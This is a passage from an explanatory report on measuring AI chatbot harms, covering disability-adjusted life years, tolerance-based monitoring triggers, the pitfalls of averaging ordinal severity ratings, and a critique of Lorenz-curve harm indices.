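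Researchers compare illness with early death using disability-adjusted life years. A year of life lost counts as one, and a year of illness counts as a fraction, or weight, that depends on its severity. Suppose a chatbot leaves 500,000 people mildly depressed for six months each. If the weight for mild depression is 0.1, the burden is 25,000 years. An accident that kills 100 people who would each have lived another 40 years has a burden of 4,000 years. If the weight were 0.01, the chatbot's burden would be only 2,500 years, less than the accident's.

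This measure lets analysts compare a diffuse harm with a sudden one, but the result depends on a disputed weight, much as converting deaths to money depends on the value assigned to a death. It also covers only health, so it can't represent loss of privacy or public trust. Analysts should count only illness that the chatbot caused, not all illness among its users.

For now, the main difficulty is a lack of data. Bengio and colleagues say that harms such as AI-enabled scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

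### Tolerance-based monitoring

Even with good figures on prevalence, someone still has to decide when to act. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, a level or rate of change that triggers a response. They take the idea from finance, where companies compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate the problem when losses exceed the tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance at what point a disruption to their services becomes intolerable.

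For AI, Gomez and colleagues recommend three steps in order:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's figures on mental health emergencies and Anthropic's on distorted beliefs, values and actions cover overlapping but different problems, so nobody can combine them. International banking rules known as Basel II had to standardise categories of loss before banks could monitor them in this way.
2. Measure continuously. One-off research results can't show when a problem starts to grow.
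3. Set the triggers. These could be a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over several months, or a prevalence above a fixed level.

In an invented example of a trigger, 0.07% of a chatbot's users show signs of a mental health emergency in a normal week. The company checks a random sample of a million users each week and expects to find 700 cases. That count would vary by about 26 from week to week by chance. A trigger at 780 cases, about three times that variation above the expected count, would detect a rise of about 11%. In a sample of 10,000 users, the company would expect only seven cases, and even a doubling to 14 might be chance.

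False alarms are a problem too. If the company checks 20 such indicators every week, triggers at this level would go off about 1.4 times a year even if nothing had changed. Requiring a second high week before escalating would remove most of these alarms but would delay escalation by a week.

A moving baseline is as risky here as it is for comparing models. If the company compares each month with the one before, a rise of 1% a month might never trigger a response, yet prevalence would be 82% higher after five years. Even with a fixed baseline, a harm that was already too common when monitoring began would look normal. There should therefore also be an absolute limit, like the one the Bank of England requires.

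Gomez and colleagues point out that the companies with most of the data have the least incentive to report problems. They argue for mandatory reporting and think reliable baselines will probably need data from several developers. Without agreed categories, each company would in effect choose its own baseline and could treat its current level of harm as normal.

### Why severity scores can't be averaged

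Many harms have no unit of measurement and no reliable estimate of prevalence, so analysts rate them on scales such as 1 to 5. These scales are ordinal, which means that level 4 is worse than level 3, but not necessarily by as much as level 3 is worse than level 2.

Taking an average treats the distances between severity levels as equal. Suppose one chatbot has two incidents at level 3, and another has one at level 1 and one at level 4. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first seems worse. If the fourth level were labelled "10" instead of "4", the order of the levels would be the same, but the second chatbot's average would be 5.5 and it would seem worse.

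Counting incidents at or above each level avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels. The first chatbot has more incidents at level 3 or above, and the second has more at level 4. Neither is worse at every level, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much worse level 4 is than level 3.

### Two attempts with Lorenz curves

Two recent papers try to reduce ordinal ratings to a single score with Lorenz curves, which economists use to show income inequality. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, analysed 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They ranked nine groups of affected people and organisations, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top, and calculated how often each kind of harm affected each group. The area under a modified Lorenz curve gives a score called AIH, from 0 to 1. Political and economic harm scored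 highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

AIH treats every step from one rank to the next as equal, although it was meant to avoid assumptions about the distances between ranks, and Vei and colleagues say it makes none. They show that AIH is a linear function of an older index based on the average rank, and averaging ranks treats the steps as equal. With nine groups, AIH equals (average rank − 0.5) / 9.

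The ranking also considers only who suffers the harm, not how badly, so a worker's death would count for less than an inconvenience to the general public. Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and tested the effect of changing it. Randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times made little difference to the order of the harms, but across all possible rankings the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The method is therefore stable when people nearly agree on the ranking but of little help when they strongly disagree.

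Giudici and colleagues use MIT's severity ratings for incidents, so they do not need to rank the victims. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct harm, environmental damage had the lowest AIH score of the ten kinds of harm, at 0.2499. A kind of harm gets a score of 0.25 if every incident is rated 1 on the scale from 0 to 5.

They then combined the three sets of ratings with a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several measurements at once, and calculated related measures of concentration. Environmental damage came first on these measures, with 0.461 on the main index, because the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. If all the incidents were at one level in all three sets of ratings, the index would be 0.462, whether that level was the lowest, catastrophic or anything in between.

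Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't mean greater severity, and recommend also considering AIH and other evidence. They suggest the index may still help identify harms that need a closer look. For environmental damage, the index mostly shows that nearly all the incidents in a collection of news reports received the same low rating.

### The appearance of precision

A score such as 0.4612 looks like a measurement, but it comes from ratings on which experts can disagree. Gomez and colleagues accept a related objection to their severity levels, which treat deaths, distress and damage to democracy as comparable by putting them on one scale. They don't claim that such comparisons are neutral.

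The objection is stronger against single scores than against the scales themselves. A scale with clear descriptions can help people record incidents consistently, and a table of how many incidents reached each level doesn't imply more precision than the ratings have. Combining the levels into one number adds assumptions that readers can't easily see. Publishing the table lets readers try other assumptions.

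Analysts can also check whether a disputed judgement about severity would change a decision. Suppose a regulator has to choose which of two chatbots to investigate first. If one has more incidents at every severity level, it doesn't matter how much worse each level is than the one below. But if one has many moderate incidents and the other has a few severe ones, the choice depends on how the regulator weighs moderate incidents against severe ones, and more precise figures won't settle that.
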